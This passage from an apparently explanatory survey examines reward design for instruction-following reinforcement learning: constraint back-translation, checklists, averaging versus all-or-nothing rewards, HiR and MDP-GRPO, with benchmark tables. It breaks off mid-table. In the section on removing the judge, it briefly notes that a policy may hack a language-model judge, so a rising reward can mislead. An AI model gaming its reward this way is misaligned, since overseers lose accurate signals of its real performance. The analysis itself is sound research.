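One of the paper's experiments suggests that many seed answers don't fit the rewritten prompts. When Guo, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the rewritten prompts paired with the original seed answers, it averaged 18.3% on their test, compared with 27.0% when the same answers were paired with the original prompts. If the seed answers met the added constraints, stating those constraints in the prompt should have helped, or at least done little harm. The paper attributes the drop to inconsistencies between prompts and answers,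 but doesn't say whether those come from errors in the filter or from changes made while rewriting. In either case, having a seed answer doesn't prove that a prompt's constraints can all be met.

### Constraint back-translation and VerInstruct

The idea of deriving constraints from answers is older than RECAST. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Constraint Back-translation Improves Complex Instruction Following of Large Language Models*, named it *constraint back-translation*, after a machine translation technique that produces extra training pairs by translating target-language text back into the source language. They worked backwards because even strong models break some constraints when a prompt contains many, so answers generated from constraints written in advance are often wrong and need filtering. It is easier to identify constraints that an existing answer already meets.

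The researchers used Llama 3 70B to generate constraints for answers from four public datasets. As examples, they gave it 13 common constraint types, which they had found by reading 200 real conversations between users and a chatbot from the ShareGPT collection. The model then checked its constraints against the answers, and the researchers checked 50 prompts and answers by hand and found little noise.

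Qi and colleagues also argued that answers written without constraints are better. They took 100 prompts from IFEval and FollowBench and had Llama 3 70B answer each one with and without its constraints. GPT-4o, as judge, less often gave the constrained answers full marks for engagingness, clarity, fluency and coherence. This is a good reason to use back-translation for supervised fine-tuning, but not for reinforcement learning, where the policy has to write under the constraints anyway. The remaining advantage of back-translation in reinforcement learning is that at least one answer should meet all the constraints together.

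Peng and colleagues used back-translation to build *VerInstruct*, the training dataset for *VERIF*. They sampled 25,000 prompts with answers from the same four datasets and gave each pair to Llama 3.1 70B. For each of ten aspects, including writing style, the emphasis of the content, forbidden expressions, and the order of priority among several tasks, the model had to write a one-sentence constraint of 10 to 20 words, or "NULL" if the answer provided no basis for one. Programs produced the length constraints from the answer's actual length. Another model wrote the checking code for hard constraints. The team looked over this code and found almost no errors. The soft constraints received the tag "LLM", meaning a judge would assess them during training.

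Peng and colleagues removed prompts with fewer than two constraints, which left about 22,000 prompts with an average of 6.2 constraints each. They count 77.7% of the constraints as soft, or nearly five per prompt. The share that needs a judgement about meaning is lower, because they count every format constraint as soft and code can check some of those.

Unlike Qi and colleagues, they describe no step that checks the soft constraints against the answer. This may not matter much for reinforcement learning. If the model mistakes a neutral answer for a humorous one, the new prompt asks for humour, and the policy can learn to provide it without seeing the old answer. The mistake does harm only if the constraint is meaningless or conflicts with another, such as a request for a solemn tone.

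A more serious limitation for soft constraints is that back-translation can only produce constraints that the seed answers already meet. Qi and colleagues compared a model fine-tuned on their data with one fine-tuned on Conifer, a dataset in which GPT-4 wrote the constraints before the answers. Their model did better on FollowBench's mixed constraints but much worse on style. They suggest that their seed answers were too similar in style to yield varied constraints. A large collection of calm, informative answers will repeatedly produce "use a clear and informative tone" and rarely a request for an apology. RECAST depends on its seed answers in the same way, although they cover a wide range of writing, including fiction, advertising and legal text.

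### Checklists drawn up from the prompt

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes the second approach, called RLCF (reinforcement learning from checklist feedback). RLCF takes its prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between chatbots and users around the world, and adds nothing to them. A model writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each prompt, and an answer should count as acceptable if and only if it earns a "yes" to every question. Each question has a weight from 0 to 100 for its importance, which makes the checklist a *rubric*.

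The researchers tried two ways of writing the checklists. In the *direct* method, a model extracts the questions from the prompt, and these tend to restate parts of the prompt. In the *candidate-based* method, four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters first answer the prompt. The much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is then given these answers, which range from poor to decent, and lists all the ways an answer could fail. The researchers rated both kinds of checklist by hand for 50 prompts and used GPT-4o to rate them for 500.

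| | By hand: candidate-based | By hand: direct | GPT-4o: candidate-based | GPT-4o: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall (%) | 56.0 | 38.0 | 51.2 | 40.6 |
| One matter per question | 90.0 | 68.0 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| Comprehensive | 82.0 | 74.0 | 64.8 | 69.2 |
| Objective | 91.9 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 88.9 |
| Follows naturally from the prompt | 93.9 | 94.9 | 85.1 | 88.0 |

Both sets of ratings are higher overall for the candidate-based method, which the researchers used to write checklists for 130,000 prompts. But the ratings differ on which method is more comprehensive, even though the paper describes the trends as consistent. They also differ on how often a question covers more than one matter, a problem for which the researchers marked the direct checklists down heavily and GPT-4o hardly at all. A judge asked "Is the reply apologetic and free of blame?" has to give a single verdict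 on two things, and another model reviewing the checklist may miss the problem.

The researchers broke this rule by adding the same item to every checklist, with the full weight of 100. They did this to stop the trained models from writing an overview of an answer instead of the answer, as they sometimes did in early experiments. The item requires the answer to address the request directly, without irrelevant material, and to suit the context, whether that is professional, friendly, formal or neutral. Every prompt in the dataset therefore has at least one soft criterion about tone, though a very general one.

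A checklist can include many criteria that the user didn't state. One WildChat user asked how dyspraxia, a disorder of coordination, affects incident command in the fire service. The checklist tests whether the answer explains this, flows logically, covers several effects, is free of irrelevant information and is concise. The user mentioned only the first. Since the policy isn't given the checklist, the other four act as hidden grading criteria that reward qualities most readers would want. They can't teach the policy to obey an instruction to be concise, because the prompt doesn't contain one.

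| | RECAST | VerInstruct | RLCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the prompts | Written by a model for invented personas | Four public instruction datasets | Conversations with real users |
| Source of the constraints | An existing answer | An existing answer | The prompt and several weaker answers |
| Does the policy see them? | Yes | Yes | Only those the user stated |
| Number of prompts | 29,939 | About 22,000 | 130,000 |

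### Which constraints are worth judging

Constraints taken from a single answer are more likely to be compatible than constraints combined at random, because the answer already satisfies them. Errors in filtering and rewriting weaken this guarantee but don't remove the advantage. A prompt with 13 randomly combined constraints would very often contain a clash. Back-translation would also be unlikely to produce Pyatkin and colleagues' request for a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice, because nobody would have written that recipe.

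The disadvantage is that a description of one answer isn't necessarily something a user would ask for. Guo, Liu and colleagues give "Mention key testimonies from friends and financial experts" as an example of a soft constraint, and ending the answer with the word "HARMONY" as an example of a hard one. These make sense as notes on a particular text, but few people would ask for them in advance, and fewer would make 13 such demands at once. Training on them may still teach a model to read long prompts carefully, but it's less obvious that it teaches the model what a shop means by "apologetic".

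Vague constraints are a separate problem, and a filter like RECAST's does almost nothing about them. It removes only the constraints that the seed answer fails to meet, and hardly any competent answer will clearly fail "be engaging". RECAST's helpfulness category is likely to produce such constraints. If the judge accepts every answer in a group, the constraint has no effect on the advantages. If the judge's verdicts are inconsistent, the effect can be large. Suppose four replies are equally good and all meet the other nine of ten constraints, but the verdict on "be engaging" is random and happens to pass only two of them. When the reward is the average over the constraints, the replies earn 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.9, and GRPO turns these into advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Guo, Liu and colleagues argue that averaging over many constraints dilutes the judge's mistakes. It does so in the reward,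 but when the answers otherwise tie, dividing by the standard deviation undoes the dilution.

A better test of a constraint would be to sample several answers and keep the constraint only if some answers meet it, some don't, and the judge gives the same verdicts when asked again. RLCF comes closest to this. It drafts its checklists from flawed answers, and before training it keeps only the pairs of answers that differ most on at least one checklist item.

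Starting from flawed answers should also help with constraints that forbid something. A model given a good reply to the shop's customer will probably propose an apologetic tone, because the reply contains an apology. It is much less likely to propose "free of blame", because no words in the reply point to that constraint. If the model is also given a weak reply that blames the customer for not updating the firmware, "free of blame" becomes an obvious item for the list.

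None of the three papers compares its prompts with the others', so there is no direct evidence about which kind trains a model best. But a developer could combine the approaches by collecting real customer messages, having weak models answer them, deriving constraints from their mistakes, and writing those constraints into the prompts so that the policy learns to follow them.

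## From the judge's verdicts to a reward

GRPO needs one number for each answer. A judge can supply that number directly, or it can return several verdicts that a formula combines. So a developer with a set of judgeable constraints still has to decide what to ask the judge and how to combine its replies. Both decisions affect which answers the policy learns to produce, even if every verdict is correct.

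### What to ask the judge

The simplest option is to ask the judge for one overall score. Olmo 3's reward for general chat is a single score between 0 and 1 for each answer, which the judge compares with a reference answer where there is one. The judge that Yoon and colleagues tested against CALIF also gave one rating. An overall score can reflect qualities that nobody thought to list. But it leaves the weight of each constraint to the judge, and the developer can't tell from a score of 6 out of 10 whether the reply blamed the customer.

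In VERIF, Peng and colleagues give the judge all the soft constraints at once, and it returns 1 if the answer meets every one and 0 otherwise. They chose this form to save computation, since each answer needs only one call to the judge. But that call is harder, because for the shop's prompt the judge has to consider tone, blame and clarity before giving a single verdict.

They suspect this difficulty explains why the choice of judge mattered so much. The model trained with QwQ-32B, the reasoning judge, scored 84.5% on IFEval, and the one trained with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 76.9%. The explanation is plausible but not certain, because the two models were only one point apart on CFBench, which has many more soft constraints than IFEval.

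Guo, Liu and colleagues have the judge check each soft constraint separately. Their paper includes an evaluation prompt for this, and the judge in training presumably used a similar one. The judge receives the instruction, the answer and one constraint, and must give an analysis and a "Yes" or "No" while ignoring every other requirement. In the prompt's example, the instruction asks for a poem followed by the words "Generation complete", and the constraint is that the poem is by Li Bai. The answer quotes a poem by Li Bai but leaves out the closing words. The correct verdict is "Yes", because the missing words fall under a different constraint.

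The prompt also allows no partial credit: "Even if there is a small error or ambiguous content, it cannot be 'Yes.'" If a constraint applies to "each" or "all" of something, one exception is enough for a "No". These rules work well for a constraint like "give an example in each paragraph". They are harder to apply to "apologetic", because a reply can be more or less apologetic and most business letters are a little ambiguous in tone. A judge that follows the rules closely will reject some acceptable apologies, and a more relaxed judge will accept some poor ones.

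Asking about each constraint separately also requires more verdicts. RECAST's prompts have 8.6 soft constraints on average, and the policy samples 16 answers to each prompt, so the judge gives about 138 verdicts per prompt, compared with 16 for VERIF.

With a weighted rubric, as in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the shop could make "free of blame" count for more than "clear". In RLCF, the model that writes the checklist also sets the weights.

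### Four formulas and four replies

Let fᵢ be 1 if the code check or the judge finds that an answer meets constraint i, and 0 otherwise, and let n be the number of constraints. RECAST uses the mean as its reward:

R = (1/n) · (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

VERIF uses only two verdicts. H is 1 if the answer passes every code check, and S is 1 if the judge decides that it meets every soft constraint:

R = (H + S) / 2

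An *all-or-nothing* reward multiplies the verdicts, so a single failure makes the whole reward zero:

R = f₁ · f₂ · … · fₙ

Peng and colleagues mention multiplying H and S instead of averaging them, which would be equivalent. Guo, Liu and colleagues also use the product, but only to score trained models on their test.

A weighted rubric gives item i the weight wᵢ:

R = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

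Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1 and doesn't change GRPO's advantages.

Suppose the policy writes four replies to the shop's customer. Reply A is a good letter that mentions firmware without explaining it. Reply B is a good letter that omits the word "refund". Reply C is short and mentions a refund, but it blames the customer in technical language and doesn't apologise. Reply D apologises at length, exceeds the word limit, doesn't mention a refund, and is accusing and hard to follow.

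| Reply | Under 120 words | "refund" | Apologetic | Free of blame | Clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the shop's rubric has a weight of 100 for "free of blame", 80 for "apologetic", 60 for "clear", 40 for "refund" and 20 for the word limit. The next table shows each reply's reward, with its advantage in brackets.

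| Reply | RECAST's mean | VERIF's average | All-or-nothing | Weighted rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 (+0.96) | 0.5 (+0.58) | 0 (0) | 0.80 (+0.88) |
| B | 0.8 (+0.96) | 0.5 (+0.58) | 0 (0) | 0.87 (+1.10) |
| C | 0.4 (−0.58) | 0.5 (+0.58) | 0 (0) | 0.20 (−1.10) |
| D | 0.2 (−1.35) | 0 (−1.73) | 0 (0) | 0.27 (−0.88) |

RECAST's mean separates the two good letters from the two bad ones. VERIF's average gives A and C the same score, because both pass the code checks and fail the judge's single question. A fails it because of one unexplained word, and C because it gets everything else wrong. GRPO therefore raises the probability of C, the rude letter, by exactly as much as that of A, a good one.

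This changes if we add a fifth reply that meets all five constraints. VERIF's rewards become 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5, so A, B and C have advantages of zero and only the fifth reply has a positive advantage. VERIF's reward therefore works best when the policy can already meet all the soft constraints some of the time.

The all-or-nothing reward gives this group no signal. That would happen often with long lists of constraints. When Guo, Liu and colleagues tested models on prompts with at least 15 constraints, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, met all of them only 13.5% of the time. Their own fine-tuned Llama model did so 4.5% of the time before reinforcement learning. If every prompt were equally hard for the Llama model, about 48% of groups of 16 answers would contain no complete success. Real prompts vary in difficulty, so the true share is probably higher.

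The rubric ranks C below D, although C meets twice as many constraints. That ranking is right only if the shop cares most about blame and apology. A developer who uses RECAST's mean is also choosing weights, all of them equal.

### What averaging permits

Replies A and B get the same mean because each breaks one constraint. B's missing "refund" lowers the mean as much as A's unexplained technical word. If the customer had asked for a refund, the shop would probably consider B's omission much worse.

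Zhang and colleagues call this problem *reward ambiguity*, because two answers can have the same average while failing in different ways. They add that an answer with a higher average may still be worse on a particular constraint, so reinforcing it can teach the model to neglect that constraint. In Guo, Liu and colleagues' method, each constraint gets its own verdict, but GRPO receives only the mean of those verdicts, so the reward is not the independent channel for each constraint that they describe.

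The policy can therefore make up for failing a difficult hard constraint by meeting an easy soft one. This is often only temporary. Once all the answers in a group are apologetic, for example, the constraint on tone no longer affects their advantages, and the remaining differences come from constraints that the policy doesn't yet meet reliably.

The trade can become permanent when constraints conflict. Suppose the policy can write a clear, apologetic letter of 160 words that meets every constraint except the word limit. To stay under 120 words, it has to cut the explanation and most of the apology, and so fails two soft constraints. The long letter earns 0.8 and the short one 0.6. GRPO will train the policy to ignore the word limit, and later training won't correct this unless the policy happens to find a short letter that also meets the soft constraints.

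With RECAST's 13.4 constraints per prompt, a response that breaks one hard constraint loses only about 7% of the maximum reward. In VERIF, a response that breaks any hard constraint loses half of the maximum, however many soft constraints there are. A small deduction is more appropriate for a lapse in tone than for an error in a legal notice that must appear word for word. For a requirement like the legal notice, the developer could set the whole reward to zero when its check fails, and otherwise average the scores for the other constraints.

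The first 200 steps of Guo, Liu and colleagues' training give some evidence of how these trades develop. The share of answers that met all their soft constraints rose from 54.0% to 57.5% in the first 100 steps, then slipped to 55.5%. The share that met all their hard constraints rose from 4.8% to 10.9% over the 200 steps. The researchers conclude that the policy learned the easier soft constraints first and the hard ones later. The figures fit that account, but the changes in the soft-constraint share are small enough to be noise. The gain on hard constraints suggests that averaging didn't stop this policy from improving on them in general, though it may have done so on prompts where the constraints competed.

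### Why the verdicts are yes or no

Guo, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some constraints are a matter of degree: two answers can both be helpful while one is much more helpful than the other. They still use binary verdicts because they prioritize training a model to meet many constraints at once (*breadth*) over how well an answer meets any one of them (*depth*). They also argue that a yes-or-no question is easier for a judge than a graded score and gives more stable results.

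Once the judge answers "Yes", the policy earns no extra reward for a better response. The judge would probably count both "We are sorry for any inconvenience" and a sincere apology for the week the customer spent without internet as apologetic. Since both earn the same reward, the policy may well settle on the stock phrase, which is easier to produce.

One way to recover some of the depth is to split the constraint into smaller questions, such as whether the letter acknowledges the particular problem and whether it accepts responsibility. This keeps the verdicts binary, but the policy then learns whatever version of an apology those questions describe. Another way is to use the judge's probability of answering "Yes" rather than its answer, much as Bai and colleagues used a model's probabilities as labels in *Constitutional AI*. That produces a graded reward with no extra computation, but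 it measures the judge's confidence, which isn't quite the same as how apologetic the letter is. Guo, Liu and colleagues leave combining their method with graded scores to future work.

### Partial credit against an overall verdict

A checklist gives partial credit, unlike an overall yes-or-no verdict. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues compared the two using judges separate from the policy, although the title refers to a variant in which the policy judges its own answers. In their example, a user asks for two mystery novels in a numbered list, with an author and a reason for each, and "Happy reading!" at the end. A response that leaves out both authors meets four of the five requirements and earns 0.8, while one that only expresses a preference for science fiction earns 0. An overall verdict would fail both responses.

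In their analysis, averaging several verdicts reduces the noise in the reward, as long as the judge's errors are sufficiently independent. But it also moves the reward away from the real goal, which is an answer that meets every requirement.

Suppose that a judge is right 90% of the time, whether it is giving an overall verdict or checking a single constraint, and that its errors are independent. The table illustrates both effects by showing how often the better of two replies gets the higher reward.

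| Replies compared | Reward | Better reply ahead | Tie | Worse reply ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 constraints met, against 4 of 5 | Overall verdict | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| | Mean of five verdicts | 66% | 26% | 8% |
| 4 of 5 constraints met, against 2 of 5 | Overall verdict | 9% | 82% | 9% |
| | Mean of five verdicts | 88% | 10% | 2% |

An overall verdict distinguishes a complete answer from a nearly complete one better than a checklist does, because the whole reward depends on that difference. It is useless for comparing two incomplete answers, since both should fail and will get different verdicts only if the judge makes an error. The checklist should therefore help most when complete answers are rare. It should also help if the judge is more accurate on single questions than on the overall one, contrary to the assumption of equal accuracy.

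Dash and colleagues had DeepSeek R1 write a checklist for each of about 56,000 prompts. The policy was Command R7B, a small model from Cohere, and the judge was either GPT-OSS-20B or GPT-OSS-120B, both open models from OpenAI. The reward was the share of checklist items that the judge accepted, with every item weighted equally. Although the prompts had constraints that code could check, the researchers kept those checks out of the reward. They then tested the trained models on IFEval, which uses no judge.

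| Reward used in training | IFEval score |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 73.9 |
| Overall verdict, 20B judge | 80.8 |
| Checklist, 20B judge | 84.2 |
| Overall verdict, 120B judge | 85.6 |
| Checklist, 120B judge | 85.0 |
| Code checks | 88.9 |

The checklist helped with the smaller judge and made no real difference with the larger one. This may be because the smaller judge overlooks individual failures when it assesses a whole answer, and the larger one seldom does. The evidence for the 3.4-point advantage is modest. If the score counts whole prompts, the difference is only about 18 of IFEval's prompts, and another training run could easily shift the result by a point or two.

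The contents of the checklist mattered more than that. After 200 steps with the smaller judge, the policy had reached 75.1 with checklists written by the starting model, 82.4 with DeepSeek R1's, and 85.9 with the prompts' true constraints as the checklist. The judge also has to be good enough to answer the checklist's easy questions correctly. When the starting model served as a fixed judge, using DeepSeek R1's checklists, the policy hardly improved.

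This is the cleanest comparison of the two forms of reward, but its results cover only hard constraints. A judge giving an overall verdict has to detect a wrong word count or a missing keyword, and judges are known to be weak at counting. But a judge can probably tell from a single reading whether a letter is rude, so an overall verdict might be less of a disadvantage for tone. However, a judge that rates a letter's tone highly may also overrate its clarity, and averaging can't remove errors that occur together.

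### When every reply earns the same reward

Partial credit reduces the number of groups in which all answers tie, but some remain. Zhang and colleagues deal with these by changing the prompt instead of the reward. Their method, *Hindsight instruction Replay* (HiR), takes a failed answer, deletes the constraints it didn't meet from the prompt, and trains on the answer as a complete success for the shortened prompt. Reply A breaks only the clarity constraint. Without that constraint, the prompt asks for an apologetic, blameless reply under 120 words that uses the word "refund", and A earns full marks.

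The policy also trains on the original prompt, where reply A earns 0 under HiR's all-or-nothing reward. The same letter therefore earns a reward only when the prompt doesn't ask for clarity. According to Zhang and colleagues, this contrast teaches the model which constraint the answer missed, which an average can't do.

For each prompt, the policy writes six answers, and HiR picks two failures to replay, ranking the failed answers by the sum of two terms. The first is the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures its uncertainty while writing the answer. The published formula adds this up over all the tokens, so it also favours long answers. The second is the share of constraints met, multiplied by a weight that starts at 2 and grows by 5% per training step, doubling about every 14 steps. As the weight grows, selection shifts from varied answers to answers that nearly succeeded.

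Zhang and colleagues compared HiR with ordinary training on the all-or-nothing reward and on the mean, using the same set of about 16,000 prompts. They tested three models on seven benchmarks, counting an answer as correct only if it met every constraint. The table shows the average of the seven scores. "Random replay" is a version of HiR that replays randomly chosen failures.

| Model | Before training | All-or-nothing | Mean | Random replay | HiR |
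|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.8 | 50.7 | 51.4 | 53.2 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 52.5 | 57.5 | 58.3 | 60.9 | 61.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 61.2 | 65.9 | 66.6 | 68.0 | 69.0 |

The mean beat the all-or-nothing reward in 17 of the 21 comparisons, though by only 0.7 points on average. The gain is still notable because the benchmarks also score responses as all-or-nothing. A model can apparently learn to satisfy every constraint a little better from a reward that gives partial credit. HiR beat the mean in all 21 comparisons, by 3.2 points on average. Random replay accounts for about three-fifths of that gain, so rewriting the prompts matters more than choosing which failures to replay.

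DeepSeek-V3.1 judged the soft constraints in both training and evaluation, so some of the improvement may reflect that judge's preferences. Those preferences can't explain all of it, because HiR also did best on IFEval and on Pyatkin and colleagues' IFBench, which use only code checks.

HiR depends heavily on correct verdicts. If the judge wrongly marks reply C as free of blame, that constraint stays in the shortened prompt, and the policy receives full reward for writing an accusing letter when the prompt asks for one without blame. Under RECAST's mean, the same error would raise C's reward only from 0.4 to 0.6, the reward for a letter that meets three of the five constraints.

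In *MDP-GRPO*, Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) change the advantage formula rather than the prompts. They want to address ties and the large advantages that GRPO can give to tiny differences in reward. They also point out that an answer's advantage ignores how good its group is overall. Rewards of 1, 1, 0.8 and 0.8 produce the same advantages as rewards of 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, namely +1, +1, −1 and −1, although the first group is nearly perfect and the second is very poor.

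Their main remedy adds a fixed standard to the comparison. They imagine a neutral answer that meets each constraint with a probability of one half. Its average reward is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). The score of a real answer with reward r, measured against this standard, is

δ = 2√n · (r − 0.5)

They limit the size of both δ and the usual group-based advantage by replacing each value v with 1.25 · tanh(0.8v) if it is positive and 2 · tanh(0.8v) if it is negative. Failures therefore count for more than successes, an idea they take from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses. The final advantage is 80% of the adjusted group-based advantage plus 20% of the adjusted δ.

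If all four replies to the shop's customer meet four of the five constraints, ordinary GRPO gives each an advantage of zero, while this formula gives each about +0.20. If they all meet only one constraint, the formula gives each about −0.32. In the two groups that GRPO treated alike, the better answers now get +0.90 and +0.35, and the worse ones −0.86 and −1.44. A tied group shows the policy whether answers like these are generally good enough, but still not which one to prefer.

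To make ties less common, Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues also sample the answers at several *temperatures*, which control how random the choice of words is. A group of four might use 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.0, which mixes the policy's most predictable answer with more random ones.

The experiments used two small models, trained on 3,000 prompts with one to six constraints each. With eight answers per prompt, the complete method met every constraint on a larger share of prompts than ordinary GRPO did, for both models on all three tests. The gains were between 1.3 and 4.2 points in four of the six comparisons and under half a point in the other two. The abstract reports an improvement in strict satisfaction of up to 5.0% on Llama 3.2 3B, but the largest such gain in the results is 4.0 points, and it comes from using the fixed standard alone. Simpler versions often did better than the complete method,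 so the evidence supports the fixed standard more clearly than the full combination.

All of their training constraints were hard. They describe the method as independent of the reward's source, but warn that using it for subjective constraints would bring in a judge's biases. Its limits on the advantage would protect against only some of a judge's mistakes. If the only success among 64 answers were false, its advantage would fall from 7.9 in ordinary GRPO to 1.25 before the two parts are combined. But if random verdicts on "be engaging" gave four equally good replies advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1, the curve would change these to +0.83, +0.83, −1.33 and −1.33. The policy would still learn from noise, and the two failed replies would be penalised more than before.

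## What training with judge rewards has achieved

Four projects have trained models with such rewards and published scores from before and after training. Three use reinforcement learning, so the policy keeps writing new answers as it changes. One is VERIF. Another is *RLVC* (reinforcement learning with verifiable constraints), which Guo, Liu and colleagues apply to models they have already fine-tuned on RECAST's data. The third is Meta's *RIFL* (rubric-based instruction-following learning), which He, Li and colleagues (2025) used in *AdvancedIF* to train Llama 4 Maverick, one of the company's large open models.

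Reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), described in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, uses preference training despite its name. The starting model writes two answers to each prompt, and a judge and some code checks score both against a checklist. The model then learns by DPO to prefer the higher-scoring answer. It writes all the answers before training starts, so answers it would give later in training are never scored.

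| Method | Training | Starting model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VERIF | Reinforcement learning | Tülu 3 8B after fine-tuning | IFEval, strict | 68.4 | 84.5 |
| RLVC | Reinforcement learning | Llama 3.1 8B after RECAST fine-tuning | FollowBench, all constraints met | 57.1 | 61.8 |
| RLVC | Reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5 7B after RECAST fine-tuning | FollowBench, all constraints met | 59.6 | 63.2 |
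| RLCF | Preference training | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | FollowBench, all constraints met | 71.4 | 75.3 |
| RIFL | Reinforcement learning | Llama 4 Maverick | AdvancedIF, all criteria met | 51.4 | 58.1 |

Every score rose, but it is harder to tell how much of the rise came from the judge and how much was on soft constraints.

### VERIF against the finished Tülu 3

Peng and colleagues trained two models that had been through supervised fine-tuning but no reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt during training, and QwQ-32B judged the soft constraints. Before training, they found that the share of IFEval prompts with at least one success was over 20% higher when the models had 64 tries than when they had one, so training had plenty of occasional successes to reinforce.

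The finished Tülu 3 makes a useful comparison, because Lambert and colleagues built it from the same fine-tuned model.

| Test | Tülu 3 after fine-tuning | The same model after VERIF | Finished Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | 68.4 | 84.5 | 79.7 |
| Multi-IF, third turn | 40.3 | 54.0 | 51.2 |
| SysBench | 33.2 | 54.7 | 48.9 |
| FollowBench, average share met | 62.0 | 68.6 | 70.3 |
| CFBench | 32.0 | 42.0 | 43.0 |

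(Multi-IF tests conversations of several turns in several languages. SysBench tests obedience to a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation.)

VERIF achieved this with about 22,000 prompts, an impressive result given that the finished Tülu 3 had learned from some 271,000 preference pairs and then from code-checked rewards. VERIF leads Tülu 3 on IFEval's hard constraints but is slightly behind on FollowBench and CFBench, which contain more soft ones. VERIF's lower scores there don't show that judges are no help with soft constraints, because Tülu 3's preference pairs also came from a language model judge's ratings. Both models learned about tone and style from a judge, but at different stages of training.

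The CFBench scores call for caution because they differ between the paper's preprint and its published version. In the preprint, Peng and colleagues reported 63.0 before training, 72.0 after VERIF and 72.0 for the finished Tülu 3. The published CFBench scores are much lower for every model, although the scores on the other four tests are the same. In both versions, VERIF and Tülu 3 score about the same on CFBench. The choice of judge makes a larger difference in the published version, where the policy trained with QwQ-32B leads the one trained with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct by four points, compared with one point in the preprint. The larger gap fits better with the suspicion that giving one verdict on all the soft constraints takes a strong judge.

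The reasoning model improved as well, from 59.9 to 75.6 on IFEval and from 53.9 to 61.0 on FollowBench.

VERIF also seems to have avoided the loss of quality that Pyatkin and colleagues found after training on code checks alone. The fine-tuned Tülu 3's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 7.9% to 22.0%, and its score on grade-school mathematics rose from 78.8 to 83.4. However, its win rate had little room to fall, whereas Pyatkin and colleagues' model started much higher and fell only to about the level that Tülu 3 reached with VERIF. The reasoning model's win rate started at 16.6% and fell by about a percentage point.

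### Taking the judge away

Isolating the judge's contribution requires training the same model on the same prompts with part of the reward removed, because a comparison of scores before and after training can't separate the judge's effect from that of everything else in the method. Peng and colleagues trained the fine-tuned Tülu 3 this way.

| What the reward covered | IFEval, strict | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench, published | CFBench, preprint |
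|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 68.4 | 40.3 | 32 | 63 |
| Code for hard, judge for soft (VERIF) | 84.5 | 54.0 | 42 | 72 |
| Judge for all constraints | 81.7 | 51.2 | 41 | 70 |
| Judge for soft constraints only | 76.2 | 52.0 | 39 | 73 |
| Code for hard constraints only | 74.7 | 46.0 | 32 | 59 |

The best evidence that a judge adds something is that training without it yields no gain on CFBench, while training without the code keeps most of the gain. In the preprint's figures, the model trained without the judge ends up worse than it started.

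The comparison favours the judge in one respect, because more than three-quarters of the constraints in VERIF's prompts count as soft. The code-only run therefore had far less to learn from, and nothing on prompts with no hard constraint. Part of the judge's benefit may come from providing more rewards, of whatever kind. Pyatkin and colleagues did far better on IFEval with code checks alone, using prompts written for the purpose and a stronger starting model, so the code-only run's 74.7% is a poor guide to what code can do for hard constraints. More hard constraints seem less likely to have raised the CFBench score much.

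When QwQ-32B judged everything and was the sole source of reward, it produced a model within three points of the full method on all three tests, even though it had done badly on hard constraints in the pilot. Its reward also climbed higher and faster during training than the code's reward did. Peng and colleagues suspect that a judge is easier for the policy to fit, or to hack, than a program. The faster climb didn't lead to a better model than the full method, so a rising reward is weak evidence of improvement.

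*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* reports a similar experiment for preference training and splits its FollowBench results by constraint type. "Content" constraints specify what an answer must cover, such as the effect of inflation on an interest-rate decision.

| How RLCF scored the answers | All types | Format | Style | Situation | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.4 | 60.0 | 87.3 | 78.1 | 60.0 |
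| Judge and code | 75.3 | 64.0 | 90.7 | 80.0 | 66.4 |
| Judge only | 73.8 | 68.7 | 91.3 | 80.0 | 55.2 |
| Code only | 73.6 | 62.7 | 90.7 | 81.8 | 59.2 |

Adding the judge to code-only training raises the overall score by 1.7 points, much less than in VERIF. The style score, for the type of constraint closest to the shop's "apologetic in tone", stays at 90.7, perhaps because the starting model was already good at style. The content score rises by 7.2 points. But training with the judge alone gives a content score of 55.2, lower than the starting model's. The content scores are all multiples of 0.8, which suggests there were 125 prompts, so 7.2 points would be nine answers.

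In the same experiment on a weaker model, Qwen2.5 7B before any instruction tuning, adding code checks had the opposite effect. After RLCF training, the model met all constraints on 55.3% of FollowBench prompts without code checks and 51.7% with them. Ordinary fine-tuning on chatbot conversations reached 55.8%. Differences of two or three points in either direction are too small to support strong conclusions.

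### What the judge is asked matters too

The RLCF experiments also show that adding a judge isn't enough. One baseline used the same judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, with nearly the same prompt but no checklist. The judge gave each answer 25 overall scores, and the answer with the higher average counted as the better of the pair. Another baseline used Skywork, a reward model that then ranked fourth on a leading reward-model benchmark.

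| Source of the preferences | IFEval, strict | InFoBench | FollowBench, all met | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 36.2 |
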